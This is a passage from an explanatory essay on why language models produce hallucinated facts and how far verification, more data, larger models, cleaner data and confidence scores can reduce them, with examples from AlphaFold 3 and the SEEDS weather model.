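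Such a test, if reliable, rejects false candidates before they reach the user. If one in five of a model's candidates is true, the model needs five attempts on average to produce one that passes. This takes extra computing time, and setting up the test takes work. Someone must translate a mathematical claim into formal language, and if the translation is wrong, a valid proof proves the wrong claim. Code tests are also less complete than proofs. The benchmark SWE-bench accepts a software repair if it passes a set of tests, but a repair can pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody tested.

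A checker can reject a wrong birthday for Kalai, such as 3 July, only by consulting a record or someone who knows the right one, because any day of the year is a possible birthday. A few biographical errors contradict general rules, such as a death dated before a birth, but most wrong dates don't.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and checked their answers against what he knew. He also tested whether language models could do the checking. The best achieved an F1 score of 0.93 (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) at identifying hallucinations he already knew about. The benchmark still depended on a person who had the facts. Most people in the training data have no such person available to check claims about them, and a second model trained on similar text may lack the same fact as the first.

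### More data

More data helps when it adds facts or combinations that were missing. In the imaginary town, a register of births could add thousands of birthdays, but a second copy of the newspaper archive would add none. Gains may be slow on the open web because each new batch of documents also brings new facts that occur only once. Some facts will stay missing because nobody has published them.

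A model can learn systematic facts without seeing every case. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible protein sequences of 100 amino acids, according to *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026). Even 10²⁴ examples would cover only one in 10¹⁰⁶ of them, yet models predict many protein structures well because folding follows regularities. Rathkopf argues that models will still make errors wherever the examples only weakly constrain the answer, even with vastly more data.

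Training on more facts also gives a model more to memorise, so the model may need to be larger, as Hron and colleagues' results suggest. Miao and Kearns tried deliberately miscalibrating models by repeating old examples, which adds no new facts, and had mixed results.

### Larger models

A larger model can retain more of its training data and learn more complicated rules, so it makes fewer errors about facts that were in the data. It still cannot supply a birthday that the data did not include. Kalai and colleagues compare this to training an image classifier to predict a pet's birthday from its photograph, a task at which any algorithm will fail.

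A model's size also does not determine whether it declines questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some must estimate whether it has learned enough. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models 200 invented microbe names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The hallucination rate ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The small gpt-5-nano rejected 99.5% of the names, only four more than the larger gpt-5, which rejected 97.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, rejected 8%.

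Newer models seem to invent fewer references. UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки*, a Russian-language report from November 2026, describes an analysis that repeated older experiments on 20 models released since mid-2024. The newest ones almost never attributed information to nonexistent academic sources. Newer models also differ in their training, so this doesn't show that size was responsible. The analysis has not been peer-reviewed. The same report quotes the medical AI researcher Maxim Topaz, who warns that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

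### Cleaner data

Removing falsehoods from the training data prevents a model from copying them, but it doesn't supply the correct facts. If the only page that mentions a retired plumber's birthday gives the wrong date, a model trained without that page will still produce a wrong date if it guesses. Correcting the page would help more, but somebody would have to find the right date.

Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors still applies after errors are removed from the pretraining data and examples of "I don't know" are added, because it already assumes clean data and allows for such examples. Strict filtering may even create gaps in the data, because the only page that records a fact may look unreliable and be removed.

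### How science uses models that make errors

Rathkopf accepts that generative models will keep producing errors that were not in their data, and asks how scientists can still learn from these models. His answer is to judge the whole procedure around a model instead of the model alone. In that procedure, scientists use what they already know about the subject to discard doubtful output or limit what they infer from it.

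AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, uses diffusion. Some parts of proteins have no stable shape, but the model may predict neat, compact folds for them. Its developers added training examples from an earlier model that predicted loose loops in these regions. This greatly reduced the invented folds but did not eliminate them.

The developers therefore also rank many candidate structures for each molecule, using a part of the network trained to predict errors. The ranking penalises structures in which atoms from different chains overlap. It favours structures that leave more of the protein exposed, because shapeless regions are usually exposed. The chosen structure comes with a confidence score for each local region. The developers tested these scores on proteins absent from the training data and found that low scores identified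 shapeless regions.

The second example, SEEDS, starts from a few conventional weather forecasts and generates hundreds more. A generated forecast may combine a temperature and a pressure that are plausible separately but physically incompatible, which closely resembles a recombination error. SEEDS has no filter that catches every such case. But a typical set has 512 forecasts, so if ten wrongly predicted rain, the estimated chance of rain would change by at most about two percentage points. With 150, the change could reach 29 points. The method therefore works only if errors are rare and not too similar. The developers compared the resulting probabilities with past weather to check their accuracy.

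Rathkopf uses these cases to criticise Aithal and colleagues' image detector. In science, a sample that falls between clusters of training data may be a discovery. Judging whether it misrepresents the world takes knowledge of the world as well as of the training data.

Rathkopf argues that scientists rely on theory and past performance long before they test each AI prediction. He is responding to the objection that experiments alone make these predictions trustworthy, and that the models only suggest what to test. He acknowledges that it may be impossible to build a reliable procedure around a generative model in a field that lacks mature knowledge of its subject.

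### Does this work for everyday questions?

The argument also applies to everyday questions whose answers can be checked independently. A person can add up a bill again, test a spreadsheet formula on known numbers or phone a shop to confirm its opening hours. Models are not fully consistent even on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time, and the best score was 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

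This approach carries over poorly to arbitrary facts. Someone who asks when a minor composer was born usually doesn't know the answer, so she can reject a date in the wrong century but not his brother's birth year. Asking the model repeatedly gives her a set of answers something like the SEEDS forecasts, and disagreement among them is a useful warning. But a birth year is a single fact, not an average over many forecasts, and agreement is weak evidence if the model keeps making the same wrong association.

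A chatbot could attach a confidence score to each claim, as AlphaFold 3 does to each region of a protein. The scores would have to be tested on the kinds of questions people ask, because Moon's result with two quiz collections suggests that scores tuned on one kind may fail on another. Users may also dislike the scores. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues (2024) in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an explicit admission of ignorance.
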